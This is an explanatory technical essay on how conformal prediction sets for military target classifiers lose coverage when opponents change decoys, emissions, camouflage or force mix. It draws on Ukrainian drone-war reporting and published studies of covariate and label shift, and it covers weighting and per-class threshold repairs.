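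Radar can't tell decoys from real attack drones. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Associated Press that each drone is just a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude. According to Gwara Media's *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes*, the two main decoy types, Gerbera and Parody, carry radar reflectors that make them look as large as real attack drones. Experts quoted by the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso say the decoys also copy the heat signature. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) instead reports that the Parody's false signature makes defence systems mistake it for a large transport plane. Both accounts may be true of different versions. In a classifier, decoys would drift towards the class "strike drone" in the first case and "transport aircraft" in the second.

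Suppose a radar classifier's threshold was calibrated on recordings from 2023 labeled "strike drone", "cruise missile" or "aircraft". By November 2024, the decoys had violated every condition in the table.

- The list of classes was incomplete. With no label for decoys, every decoy counted as a miss, and since they were over half of the drones, coverage over the drones could not reach 50% even if the sets were right about every real one.
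- The class mix had moved, since strike drones were now a minority among the objects that looked like them.
- The label given the input had changed. An echo that meant a strike drone in 2023 now meant one less than half the time, which rules out treating the change as covariate shift.
- The inputs themselves looked different, because the drones came in swarms. Gwara Media reports that radars can show three or four simultaneous targets as one, so a single input might not even have a single true label.

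How much coverage is lost to decoys depends on the labels the user chose. A classifier that only had to identify drones would have lost little. One that had to separate armed from unarmed drones could regain its 90% coverage by adding the label "decoy" and collecting new calibration examples. But if strike drones and decoys look the same to the sensor, the prediction set will nearly always be "strike drone or decoy", which is correct but doesn't help a gunner decide whether to fire.

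The mix has also changed. In Romanenko (2025), *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, Ihnat puts the split at about half and half in February 2025. Official sources began publishing approximate counts of strike drones that September, and *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles them for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The April 2026 figure comes from the institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*.

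| Period | Drones launched | Strike drones | Strike share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 3,063 | 58% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 3,355 | 62% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 60% |
| Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 653 | about 300 | 46% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 66% |

The monthly strike share hardly changes in late 2025, but the share on single nights does. Anokhin finds that it usually drops in mass attacks and can reach 80% in small, targeted ones. If only the mix changed, the total variation distance between a month with a 60% strike share and a night with a 46% share would be 0.14, so a threshold that gave 90% coverage over the month would still give at least 76% that night. For a night with an 80% share, the minimum is 70%. Actual losses should be smaller unless coverage differs enormously between the two classes, so a change of mix alone looks like one of the milder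 things an opponent can do. The mix also keeps shifting back and forth, which makes the monthly average a poor guide to the next raid.

Even the class "decoy" has changed. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports that by October 2025 Ihnat was warning that decoys, including the Gerbera, can carry explosives. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, the same electronics specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, describes Shaheds with mock-up air-to-air missiles. The first Shahed with a real one had appeared in late 2025, so a defender who had just added the label "Shahed with missile" would then have had to deal with mock-ups too.

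Decoys on the ground work similarly. In March 2024, British defence intelligence assessed that Russia had painted silhouettes of aircraft at nine air bases and of ships on the sides of quays (Euromaidan Press, *British intel Russia uses deception techniques in Black Sea Fleet*, 2024). Few target lists would include a silhouette's true label, "painted tarmac".

### Radar and radio emissions

Opponents can change the radio or radar signals a classifier receives without changing the hardware that a camera would see. The drone war in Ukraine provides the best public record. Ukrainian jamming was becoming much more effective in the autumn of 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports that electronic interference sent 23 of 105 drones astray on 2 October and 50 of 110 on the night of 1–2 December. During those months, the Associated Press reported, Russian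 engineers were fitting drones with Ukrainian SIM cards, Starlink terminals and fibre-optic links.

A drone with a SIM card transmits like a mobile phone, so a signal that used to indicate a phone may now come from a drone. A drone with an unfamiliar radio link might not match any of the classifier's labels. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio control signal to intercept, so the classifier receives no input and returns no set. Coverage counts only the inputs that reach the classifier, so it can stay at 90% while these drones go unnoticed. Fibre-optic control has since spread, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian developers are putting it into cheaper drones to extend the range of strikes.

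By the end of 2025 Russia had also fitted Shahed-type drones with 16-element antennas that resist jamming of satellite navigation. Anokhin names these antennas among the reasons more drones got through. The share of launches that ended in a hit rose from 2.6% in February 2025 to 9.0% in March and 15.7% in April, and was 17.3% in December. This share depends on what both sides did, including where Russia aimed and how many drones it sent, so it isn't the error rate of any sensor. It is still useful as a measure of the pace of change, because something the defenders had relied on in February was working much less well by April.

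Changes in radar signals are harder to document because armed forces keep some radar settings secret. These settings, called wartime reserve modes, go unused in peacetime so that an opponent can't record them in advance, and a library of peacetime signals therefore contains no examples of them. If a classifier's labels are modes, the first use of a reserve mode is an unseen class; if the labels are types of radar, it is a new appearance of a known class. In both cases, an opponent can make the change by giving an order, without repainting or manufacturing anything. Secrecy also keeps dated cases out of the public record, and there seems to be no published test of a classifier against a wartime reserve mode.

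In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues draw a lesson about speed from the Second World War contest between radar and the devices built to counter it. The side that did better was quick to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. For an AI system, they estimate that developing a patch or countermeasure takes days to weeks, retraining personnel takes weeks and delivering software takes hours. They say the time needed to notice the problem is highly variable and depends on luck and on how often somebody checks.

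### Movement, timing and terrain

An opponent can also use the same equipment differently. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes how Russia flies its Shaheds higher to stay out of reach of small arms and anti-aircraft fire. A Ukrainian soldier told the Associated Press in November 2024 that many came in at 2,000 to 3,000 metres and dropped only on the final approach. In images from a ground camera, the same drone then appears smaller and from a different angle. Anokhin adds that a growing number of Shaheds carry cameras and modems, which let an operator adjust the route and take evasive action. A classifier that recognised Shaheds by their steady flight would lose that cue.

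Ukrainian attacks also changed where the Black Sea Fleet operated. British defence intelligence judged that by late September 2023 the strikes had reduced the fleet's ability to patrol widely and enforce a blockade in the western Black Sea. Ships moved from Sevastopol to ports further east, so images collected in the spring showed them in a harbour they had since left. On land, gaps in Ukrainian positions and drone defences allowed Russian forces to adopt infiltration tactics, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. If small groups on foot replaced armoured columns, the mix of target classes in the images would change as well as the background.

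Of all the changes here, movement comes closest to pure covariate shift, since a person would still label a frigate as a frigate in another port. The loss may be small if the classifier doesn't depend on the background or the viewing angle. *SAR automatic target recognition based on convolutional neural networks* reports an encouraging result for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds detailed images from radar echoes. A classifier was trained on ten classes from MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection from the 1990s, at a viewing angle of 17 degrees, and its average accuracy at 15, 30 and 45 degrees was 97.8%. But each MSTAR image is cropped around a single vehicle that nobody was trying to hide, so the result covers little beyond a change of angle.

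### Measured effects on military recognition models

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested whether camouflage designed by a neural network could make frigates look civilian to an image classifier. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) trained seven classifiers to tell military from civilian ships, three on 93,000 photographs of many ship types and four on 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships. Each had to make no more than three errors on 191 test images. Another network then generated patterns for part of the hull, and the researchers blended them into photographs of six frigates. Checkerboards and pieces of cruise ship in the same place had fooled none of the classifiers.

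A pattern designed against one of the frigate-and-cruise-ship classifiers fooled that classifier on five of the six frigates. It transferred poorly to other models. On one of the six frigates it fooled a deeper network trained on the same photographs, and it had no effect on the three classifiers trained on the larger collection. Løkken and colleagues then designed one pattern against four classifiers at once, aiming only to make them less certain. Each of the four classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian, and several of the remaining "military" classifications were uncertain. The researchers tested this pattern only on the models it was designed against, and in greyscale photographs rather than on a painted hull. They call some of their transfer results inconclusive.

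Camouflage can make a prediction set miss the true label just by lowering the classifier's confidence, and accurate classifiers are especially vulnerable. Suppose the true label has a softmax probability of at least 0.99 on 90% of the calibration photographs. With a 90% coverage target, prediction sets then include only labels with a probability of at least 0.99. If camouflage lowers a frigate's probability of "military" from 0.999 to 0.90, the classifier still labels it correctly, but its prediction set is empty. If the probability of "civilian" rises to 0.99, the set contains only "civilian".

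Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder countermeasure. They trained a program to find and name MSTAR's ten vehicle types in larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision, a score for both the location and the name, of 57%. Adding the simulated echo of a small metal reflector to each vehicle lowered the score to 32%, while reflectors at random places in the scene made no difference. Retraining on vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The recovery was quick because the researchers had simulated the reflectors themselves and could generate labelled examples at will, which a defender in the field can't do. Mean average precision, like accuracy, doesn't convert into coverage.

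Zhang and colleagues also put printed patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests that assumed full knowledge of the models. In the drone footage, they stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. Evidence from Ukraine fits that view, since the tyres, black paint and foam-filled drones used there required no access to any model.

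Nobody appears to have published a measurement of conformal coverage on a military classifier before and after an opponent's change. The Norwegian experiment had most of what such a measurement needs, but with six test frigates the standard error of a coverage estimate near 72% would be about 18 points. The nearest measurements use civilian photographs. In *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022), APS calibrated for 90% coverage achieved only 68% on Living-17, a benchmark in which the broad animal classes stay the same but the breeds or species within them change. A new variant of a known vehicle would be a similar change, though its designers might also intend it to avoid recognition.

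## Covariate shift: when the field looks different from the calibration data

Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input (or "covariate") occurs, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The joint distribution changes from P(x) × P(y given x) to P̃(x) × P(y given x). For example, if a certain kind of picture had a 70% chance of showing a launcher in the spring, it still has that chance in the autumn, even if such pictures have become rarer or more common.

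Suppose 90% of the calibration pictures show vehicles in the open and 10% show them partly hidden by trees. The prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of the pictures of vehicles in the open and 45% of the pictures of partly hidden vehicles, so coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. After calibration the opponent moves into woodland, and 60% of the field pictures show partly hidden vehicles. Coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45%, or 65%, for the same reason it fell when the opponent netted more of its vehicles.

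Coverage falls by the change in the mix times the difference in coverage between the two kinds of view, here 50% × 50%, or 25 percentage points. If the sets had covered both kinds at 90%, moving into the woods would not have lowered coverage. The total variation distance between the old and new mixes is 0.5, so the simple bound guarantees only 40% coverage.

Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio P̃(x)/P(x), the factor by which input x has become more or less common. Under covariate shift, the new joint distribution equals w(x) times the old one. Because w(x) does not depend on the label, every class that can produce a given picture must produce it more or less often by the same factor. Fog over a whole region roughly meets this condition, but an opponent who hides only its launchers usually violates it.

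### Measurements on ImageNet

Kasa and Taylor (2023) made the first large measurement in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*. They tested six networks, two sizes each of ResNet, ViT and DeiT. ResNets are convolutional networks, while ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They calibrated on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a coverage target of 90%, then applied the same threshold to other collections of images and averaged the results over ten random calibration splits.

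ImageNet-V2 is a near-replica of ImageNet, collected by following the original process as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as drawings and cartoons. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unedited photographs that people recognise but a ResNet-50 gets wrong. ImageNet-C degrades the ordinary validation images at five levels of severity, for instance by lowering the contrast. The table gives coverage for the smallest ResNet and the larger ViT, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

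| Test images | ResNet-50, threshold score | ViT-B, threshold score | ViT-B, RAPS | ViT-B, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9% (2.05) | 90.0% (1.19) | 89.9% (1.54) | 90.0% (4.64) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.9% (2.46) | 80.5% (1.22) | 84.3% (1.89) | 87.7% (9.10) |
| ImageNet-R | 50.4% (3.37) | 58.1% (0.95) | 67.9% (3.20) | 83.6% (27.47) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9% (3.08) | 48.6% (1.20) | 63.6% (3.13) | 80.3% (16.39) |
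| Lower contrast, average of five levels | 51.2% (2.66) | 68.2% (1.04) | 79.4% (3.20) | 91.3% (82.53) |

With the threshold score, the error rate nearly doubled on the near-replica, from 10% to 19%, although nobody had tried to make its pictures harder. For ResNet-50, coverage over the five contrast levels was 80.8%, 75.3%, 62.7%, 30.0% and 7.3%. It fell nine points at the mildest level, and most of the total drop came between the third and fifth levels.

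The 2.9% on ImageNet-A is a special case because the collection consists of a ResNet-50's mistakes. The deeper ResNet-152 reached 17.6% on the same images. The 2.9% is roughly what an opponent could achieve by searching for natural situations that defeat one particular classifier, and it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary weather.

None of these collections is a clean case of covariate shift. A drawing of a dog is still labelled "dog", and the calibration photographs included few or no drawings. But ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the 1,000 categories, so the class mix changed too. The experiments measure how a fixed threshold performs on pictures that look different, without separating the effect of covariate shift from that of other changes.

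### Which scores and models lose less

When a classifier becomes unsure, prediction sets shrink under the threshold score and grow under APS. If bad contrast spreads the probability evenly over ten labels, each gets 0.10, which is below the threshold score's fixed minimum of 0.18 in the running example, so the set is empty. APS lets more labels fit below its threshold, which preserves more of the coverage but makes the sets larger. With DeiT-B at low contrast, APS covered 98.4% of the images, but its sets averaged 216 of the 1,000 labels.

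APS gives no such protection when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives a disguised launcher 0.90 for "bus" and 0.06 for "truck", the APS scores are 0.90 and 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the set contains only "bus".

RAPS mostly landed between the two for the transformers. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2 it did worse than the threshold score, with 76.6% against 80.9%.

Kasa and Taylor conclude that the larger transformers degrade least. That fits the hardest images, where ViT-B with the threshold score covered 48.6% of ImageNet-A and the smaller ViT-S covered 37.5%. It doesn't hold everywhere. On ImageNet-V2, all six networks covered between 80.5% and 81.5% with the threshold score, and ViT-B, the most accurate, covered the least. At low contrast, DeiT-B named the right category more often than DeiT-S (72.9% against 69.1%), but its sets contained the true label less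 often (76.5% against 79.5%). DeiT-B's sets were shorter, with 1.13 labels against 1.61, so they were less likely to include a true label that had dropped to second or third in its ranking.

A higher coverage target did not remove the problem either. In a separate test with a 99% target, a ResNet-50 covered 97% of ImageNet-V2 with sets of about 51 labels. Its 3% error rate was three times the permitted 1%. Training the network to produce small sets made them slightly smaller but left coverage at 97%.

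Newer studies use foundation models, large networks trained on very broad image collections before being adapted to a task. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) trained a single new layer on top of each frozen model to classify ImageNet images and calibrated on ImageNet. They then tested three of the models, the transformers DINOv2-B and CLIP and the convolutional network VICReg, on shifted images. With the threshold score, coverage was 86.7% to 87.9% on ImageNet-V2, a smaller loss than Kasa and Taylor had found, but it still fell to between 53.1% and 64.8% on ImageNet-A. With APS, coverage on ImageNet-A was 87.9% to 91.2%, with prediction sets of 25 to 60 labels.

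That robustness of APS depends on the set-up. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP without training any new layer. These models compare a picture with a written description of each category. On ImageNet-A, with calibration and testing both restricted to its 200 categories, APS covered 81.7% with CLIP, 73.9% with SigLIP and 64.9% with OpenCLIP. With the threshold score, coverage fell to between 29% and 45%. The two studies used different classifiers and different lists of labels, so we can't tell from them which difference matters.

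Sharma and Dutta also broke down the average coverage. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings with about 50 images per category, APS had about 86% coverage overall. But 10% to 12% of the categories had coverage below 70%, where sampling noise alone would put almost none, and the worst category had zero. Coverage was 97% to 99% when the model's first guess was right and only 65% to 75% when it was wrong, so a category that the model usually misnames has low coverage even when the average is high.

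No measurement on the calibration images identified the failing categories. Accuracy, confidence and coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with coverage on the drawings. An analyst could not have inferred from good results on launchers in the spring that coverage for launchers would hold in the autumn.

### Set size is a poor alarm

Prediction sets don't always grow when conditions get worse, so an operator can't rely on their size to notice a shift. Kasa and Taylor report that average set size increases under shift, but their own figures contradict this for some models. With the threshold score, the average set of all four transformers shrank on ImageNet-R. For ViT-B it went from 1.19 labels to 0.95 while coverage fell from 90.0% to 58.1%, and for DeiT-B from 1.24 to 1.01 while coverage fell to 55.4%. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B's sets averaged 1.20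 labels, almost the same as on ordinary images, but missed the true label more than half the time.

The reason is the fixed minimum probability described above. An average below one label means that at least 5% of the sets were empty, and an operator could see those. But the other sets mostly held a single label and looked as decisive as they had before the shift.

The average size of APS sets can mislead about coverage. For CLIP on ImageNet-V2, Fillioux and colleagues measured a drop in average set size from 9.50 labels to 6.79, while coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.4%. In Kasa and Taylor's tests on the same dataset, the average APS set for DeiT-S grew from 91 labels to 133, while coverage stayed at 90%. An operator who watched only set size would have ignored the first change and raised an alarm over the second.

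### Weighting the calibration scores

The standard repair, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019), keeps the old calibration examples but weights each one according to how common its kind of input is in the field.

1. Compute the weight w(x) = P̃(x)/P(x) for each calibration example and for the new input.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of them all, including the new input's, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
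3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 90%. The score at which this happens is the threshold.
4. If the calibration shares never reach 90%, because the new input's own share is too large, return every label.

With equal weights, this gives the ordinary threshold. In the woods example, a clear view gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and an obscured view gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The 100 obscured views among 1,000 calibration examples then carry 60% of the weight. The threshold rises until weighted coverage reaches 90%. Even perfect coverage of the clear views contributes only 40 percentage points, so the sets must contain the true label for at least 83% of the obscured views, up from 45%. This makes the sets larger, possibly much larger.

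Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is often approximated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is about 265 instead of 1,000, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 265 unweighted examples.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. The method predicted a sound level, so its output was an interval instead of a set of labels. They created a shift by resampling the test data with a known weight function, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times.

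| Method, with a target of 90% | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Unweighted, no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted, after the shift | 82.2% |
| True weights, after the shift | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights, after the shift | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from field inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of coming from the field, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). The constant factor cancels when the weights are converted to shares. The procedure needs field inputs but not their labels, which helps when nobody can inspect the targets.

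If the user can tell whether a view is clear or obscured, using a separate threshold for each, as for day and night, also keeps coverage at 90% for any mix of the two. This requires examples within each group to remain exchangeable (*KMM-CP*, 2026), but it doesn't require a likelihood ratio.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests a version of conformal prediction that adapts to changes in the mix of groups without being told what the groups are. The tests used a vision transformer on 100 random mixes of images from 26 domains, with a coverage target of 95%. The standard method missed the target in a significant number of mixes, while the adaptive one met it in most. Only the mix of domains changed, as it would if an opponent moved to terrain that the calibration set already includes.

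### What weighting requires of the opponent

Weighting restores coverage only if the calibration data contain the new conditions, since it can only count old examples more heavily. If no calibration picture was obscured, P(x) is zero for such views and the weight is undefined. If very few were, the method still works formally but is useless in practice. Suppose one of 1,000 calibration pictures was obscured, and 60% of field views are. That one picture gets a weight of 600, and the effective sample size is about 3. For an obscured field view, the new input's own share of the total weight is 600/1,600, or 37.5%, which exceeds the 10% error rate allowed, so the set must contain every label.

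Returning every label is correct here, because the user knows almost nothing about obscured views. But an opponent trying to evade a classifier will look for conditions it was never exposed to. The same objection applies to the contrast and rendition experiments, since no weighting of normal photographs turns them into drawings.

The likelihood ratio must also be known or estimated well. The inputs in the wing experiment had five dimensions, and one of the two estimators, logistic regression, assumed exactly the form of shift that the researchers had built in. The other, a random forest, put the probability p that an input came from the field at 1 in about 2% of cases. That gives an infinite weight, so the researchers limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

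Images have thousands of dimensions, and a network can often tell two seasons or two cameras apart almost perfectly, so such extreme weights would be typical. Tibshirani and colleagues themselves call estimating a ratio of high-dimensional densities difficult, and Barber and colleagues list the need for an accurate ratio as a limitation of the method.

One way around this is to estimate the ratio for something simpler. If visibility has changed but pictures at a given visibility look as they did before, the user needs only the old and new shares of obscured views. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this approach for any low-dimensional cause of a high-dimensional shift. The weights 0.44 and 6 come from this method, and a day's unlabelled pictures might be enough to estimate them. But the method assumes that the user has identified everything that changed. If the opponent also hangs nets in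 the woods, visibility no longer accounts for the whole shift.

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, give up the guarantee and rely on the classifier's uncertainty instead. They measure the entropy of its probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They take the 90th percentile of the entropies over the unlabelled field inputs and, if it exceeds 1, multiply every softmax probability by it. In the running example, with a factor of 1.5, a self-propelled gun with a probability of 0.12 would count as 0.18 and enter the set. The method came close to the target coverage on all but the most severe shifts, such as ImageNet-R and the strongest loss of contrast. It depends on the classifier becoming less sure as conditions get worse, so a disguise that makes the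 classifier surer of the wrong label would produce no correction.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) makes explicit that the theory also assumes the field distribution is fixed beforehand and does not depend on the calibration data that happened to be drawn. A change of season satisfies this assumption, but an opponent who studies the system before choosing where to hide may violate it.

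### Why a disguise is not covariate shift

Everything above also assumes that P(y given x) is unchanged, but an opponent can change it without changing how the pictures look overall. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 calibration pictures show what looks like a bus, and all 200 are buses. The prediction sets contain "bus" for 180 of the 200 and never contain "launcher". Overall coverage is 90%. The opponent then replaces half the buses with launchers hidden inside bus bodies, which the classifier cannot tell apart from real buses.

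The field pictures have exactly the same distribution as the calibration pictures, so every weight equals 1 and weighting leaves the threshold unchanged. But a picture that always showed a bus now shows a launcher half the time. Of the 100 pictures that now show launchers, 90 used to have their true label in the prediction set and none do now, so coverage is zero for the disguised launchers and falls to 81% overall. Even a perfect estimate of the likelihood ratio from unlimited unlabelled pictures would not change either figure.

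Weighting can even make coverage worse. If the disguised launchers appear in addition to the buses, bus-like pictures become more common and the calibration examples that resemble them get more weight. Those examples are real buses, which the classifier may recognize easily and give low scores. The threshold then falls, which shortens sets that should be getting longer.

Movement can break the premise in the same way. If only launchers go into the woods and trucks stay on the road, a half-hidden shape that was usually a truck is now more often a launcher. The harm is greatest in poor views, where the label was already uncertain, and small where the image makes the label clear, as with a frigate photographed in another port.

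Labelled pictures of the new disguise would correct the threshold, but most prediction sets would then have to include both classes, as with strike drones and decoys. If half of the bus-like pictures are launchers, 90% coverage on those pictures requires both labels in at least 80% of their sets.

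## Label shift and targets the classifier has never seen

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, from P(y) to P̃(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x given y), stays the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a pandemic, in which far more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. An opponent produces label shift by sending more air-defence vehicles to a sector without changing the vehicles' paint, nets or radars.

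### Coverage under a new mix

Every field target belongs to exactly one class, so

coverage in the field = sum over classes of (field share of the class × coverage within the class).

Coverage within a class depends on the threshold and on the scores its members get. The user has already fixed the threshold, and under label shift the members of each class look as they did before. Coverage within each class therefore stays the same, and only the class proportions change. Here is an invented example with three classes.

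| Class | Share of calibration data | Coverage within the class | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 70% | 95% | 20% |
| Tanks | 25% | 85% | 30% |
| Air-defence vehicles | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | | 67% |

Coverage is 0.7 × 95% + 0.25 × 85% + 0.05 × 45% = 90% under the calibration mix and 0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.5 × 45% = 67% under the field mix. An opponent who fielded only air-defence vehicles would reduce coverage to 45%, which is the coverage of the worst class and the lowest any mix can produce. If only trucks remained, coverage would rise to 95%.

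As in the woods example, the loss is at most the change in the mix times the difference in coverage, here between the best and worst classes. That gives a limit of 0.5 × 50, or 25 percentage points, and the actual loss is 23. Computing this limit requires measuring coverage in each class, and with 50 air-defence vehicles the standard error of the 45% coverage is about 7 points.

The opponent can do this damage without knowing anything about the classifier. Scarce equipment is usually scarce in the training data too, so the classifier tends to recognise it worst, and an army tends to concentrate its scarce equipment where it matters most. The earlier judgement that a new mix of drones does little harm doesn't hold when coverage differs this much between classes.

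Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a change in class shares does little harm when the classes are almost perfectly separable, because the classifier nearly always ranks the right label first. They simulated three overlapping clouds of points, one per class, and changed the class shares from 10, 60 and 30% to 30, 20 and 50%. In 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction sets typically fell short of the target coverage, even though the classifier was the best possible one for the original shares. The same happened with wine quality ratings when they reversed which grades were common.

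Weighting by inputs, the repair for covariate shift, wrongly assumes here that the label probabilities for a given picture stay the same when the mix of vehicles changes. For example, a blurred picture might have had an 80% probability of showing a truck and a 20% probability of showing an air-defence vehicle at calibration time. In the field, trucks are 0.29 times as common as before and air-defence vehicles 10 times as common. The odds of a truck against an air-defence vehicle become 0.8 × 0.29 to 0.2 × 10, so the same picture now shows an air-defence vehicle with about 90% probability.

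### Rare classes in a plant collection

Coverage can differ between classes far more than in the invented example. PlantNet-300K contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, and 80% of the species supply only 11% of the images. Kasa and Taylor calibrated on 31,118 of these images with a 90% coverage target and tested on another 31,118 with the same skewed mix of species.

| Network and score | Overall coverage | Class average | Labels per set | Species below 90% |
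|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, threshold score | 89.9% | 50.5% | 1.46 | 72% |
| ResNet-152, RAPS | 90.0% | 61.0% | 2.15 | 62% |
| ResNet-152, APS | 90.0% | 64.8% | 3.67 | 57% |
| ViT-B, threshold score | 89.9% | 46.1% | 1.56 | 74% |
| ViT-B, APS | 89.9% | 74.4% | 12.37 | 43% |

The class average gives every species the same weight, however many images it has, which corresponds in the formula above to a field mix where all species are equally common. If the app's users began photographing every species equally often, ResNet-152 with the threshold score would be expected to cover 50.5% of their pictures instead of 89.9%, even though the plants themselves had not changed. An opponent who could choose the mix freely would lower coverage further by choosing the species that the prediction sets never cover.

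The last column overstates the problem. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, note that 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images. If a species has five test images, its measured coverage falls below 90% when the prediction sets miss even one of them, which happens 41% of the time even if its true coverage is exactly 90%. This noise mostly cancels out in the class average.

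Ding and colleagues got similar results with a smaller network. Ordinary sets averaged 1.57 labels, but for 421 of the 1,081 species they contained the right label at most half the time. For rare species, the classifier consistently gives the right label a probability near zero, so a single threshold chosen mainly from common species excludes it.

### Reweighting by class shares

Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt the weighting method for covariate shift to label shift. Each calibration example gets the weight w(y) = P̃(y)/P(y), its class's share in the field divided by that class's share in the calibration data. In the worked example, the weights are 0.29 for trucks, 1.2 for tanks and 10 for air-defence vehicles.

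The new case also needs a weight, but its class is unknown. The method therefore tries each label in turn, gives the new case that label's weight, and computes a separate threshold for that label. Labels with large weights get slightly higher thresholds.

The 50 air-defence vehicles among the 1,000 calibration examples now carry half the total weight. Perfect coverage of trucks and tanks would contribute only 50 percentage points, so the sets must contain the true label for at least 80% of the air-defence vehicles, up from 45%. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 185.

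This procedure guarantees 90% coverage if the user knows the true weights. If the user estimates them, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples used for the estimate grows. In the wine experiment, sets with the true weights closely matched the target, and sets with estimated weights did slightly worse.

The user can estimate the weights without labelling any field pictures. Suppose there are only trucks and air-defence vehicles, and in tests on old labelled pictures the classifier classifies 60% of air-defence vehicles and 5% of trucks as air defence. If it classifies 38% of the unlabelled field pictures as air defence, and s is the true share of air-defence vehicles among them, then 0.6s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.38, so s is 60%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that this should be easier than correcting for covariate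 shift, since the user estimates one number per class instead of a ratio over all possible pictures.

The estimate relies on the old error rates, so camouflage makes it wrong. Suppose the opponent also hangs nets over its air-defence vehicles, and the classifier now recognises only 30% of them. It then labels 0.3 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%, or 20%, of the field pictures as air defence, and the equation gives a share of 27% instead of 60%. The user therefore gives air-defence vehicles too little weight at the same time as their scores have become worse.

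A user who can't estimate the field mix can choose one to guard against. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, prove a guarantee for any weighted average of class coverages, with weights that the user picks. Under label shift, that average equals the coverage for a field mix with those proportions. The method divides each class's weight equally among its calibration examples, then computes the threshold for a target coverage raised by the largest weight on any single example. With half the weight on 50 air-defence vehicles, that weight is 0.01, so the user computes the threshold for 91% instead of 90%.

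They also show that a user can satisfy several such guarantees at once by using the highest of their thresholds. Because coverage is a weighted sum of the class shares, sets that cover two mixes at 90% also cover every blend of them at 90%. A planner could therefore choose the two or three most extreme class mixes that seem plausible in deployment and cover all their blends. The method still can't handle a class with no calibration examples. If such classes together carry more than 10% of the weight, every set must contain every label.

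### A separate threshold for each class

The other repair is to set a separate threshold for each class, as described at the start. This assumes only that a field target is exchangeable with the calibration examples of its own class, which remains true under label shift. Each class then has 90% coverage, and so does any mix of classes. The user needs no field data or estimate of the new class shares, and the guarantee is exact for any sample size.

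Using a separate threshold for each label makes the sets larger. In the worked example, the threshold for "air defence" has to rise until the sets contain that label for 90% of air-defence vehicles, and a higher threshold also adds the label to the sets of many trucks and tanks. Rare classes enlarge the sets much more, because a label with too few calibration examples goes into every set. On PlantNet-300K, Ding and colleagues found that every species had coverage above 50% with separate thresholds, but the sets averaged 780 labels.

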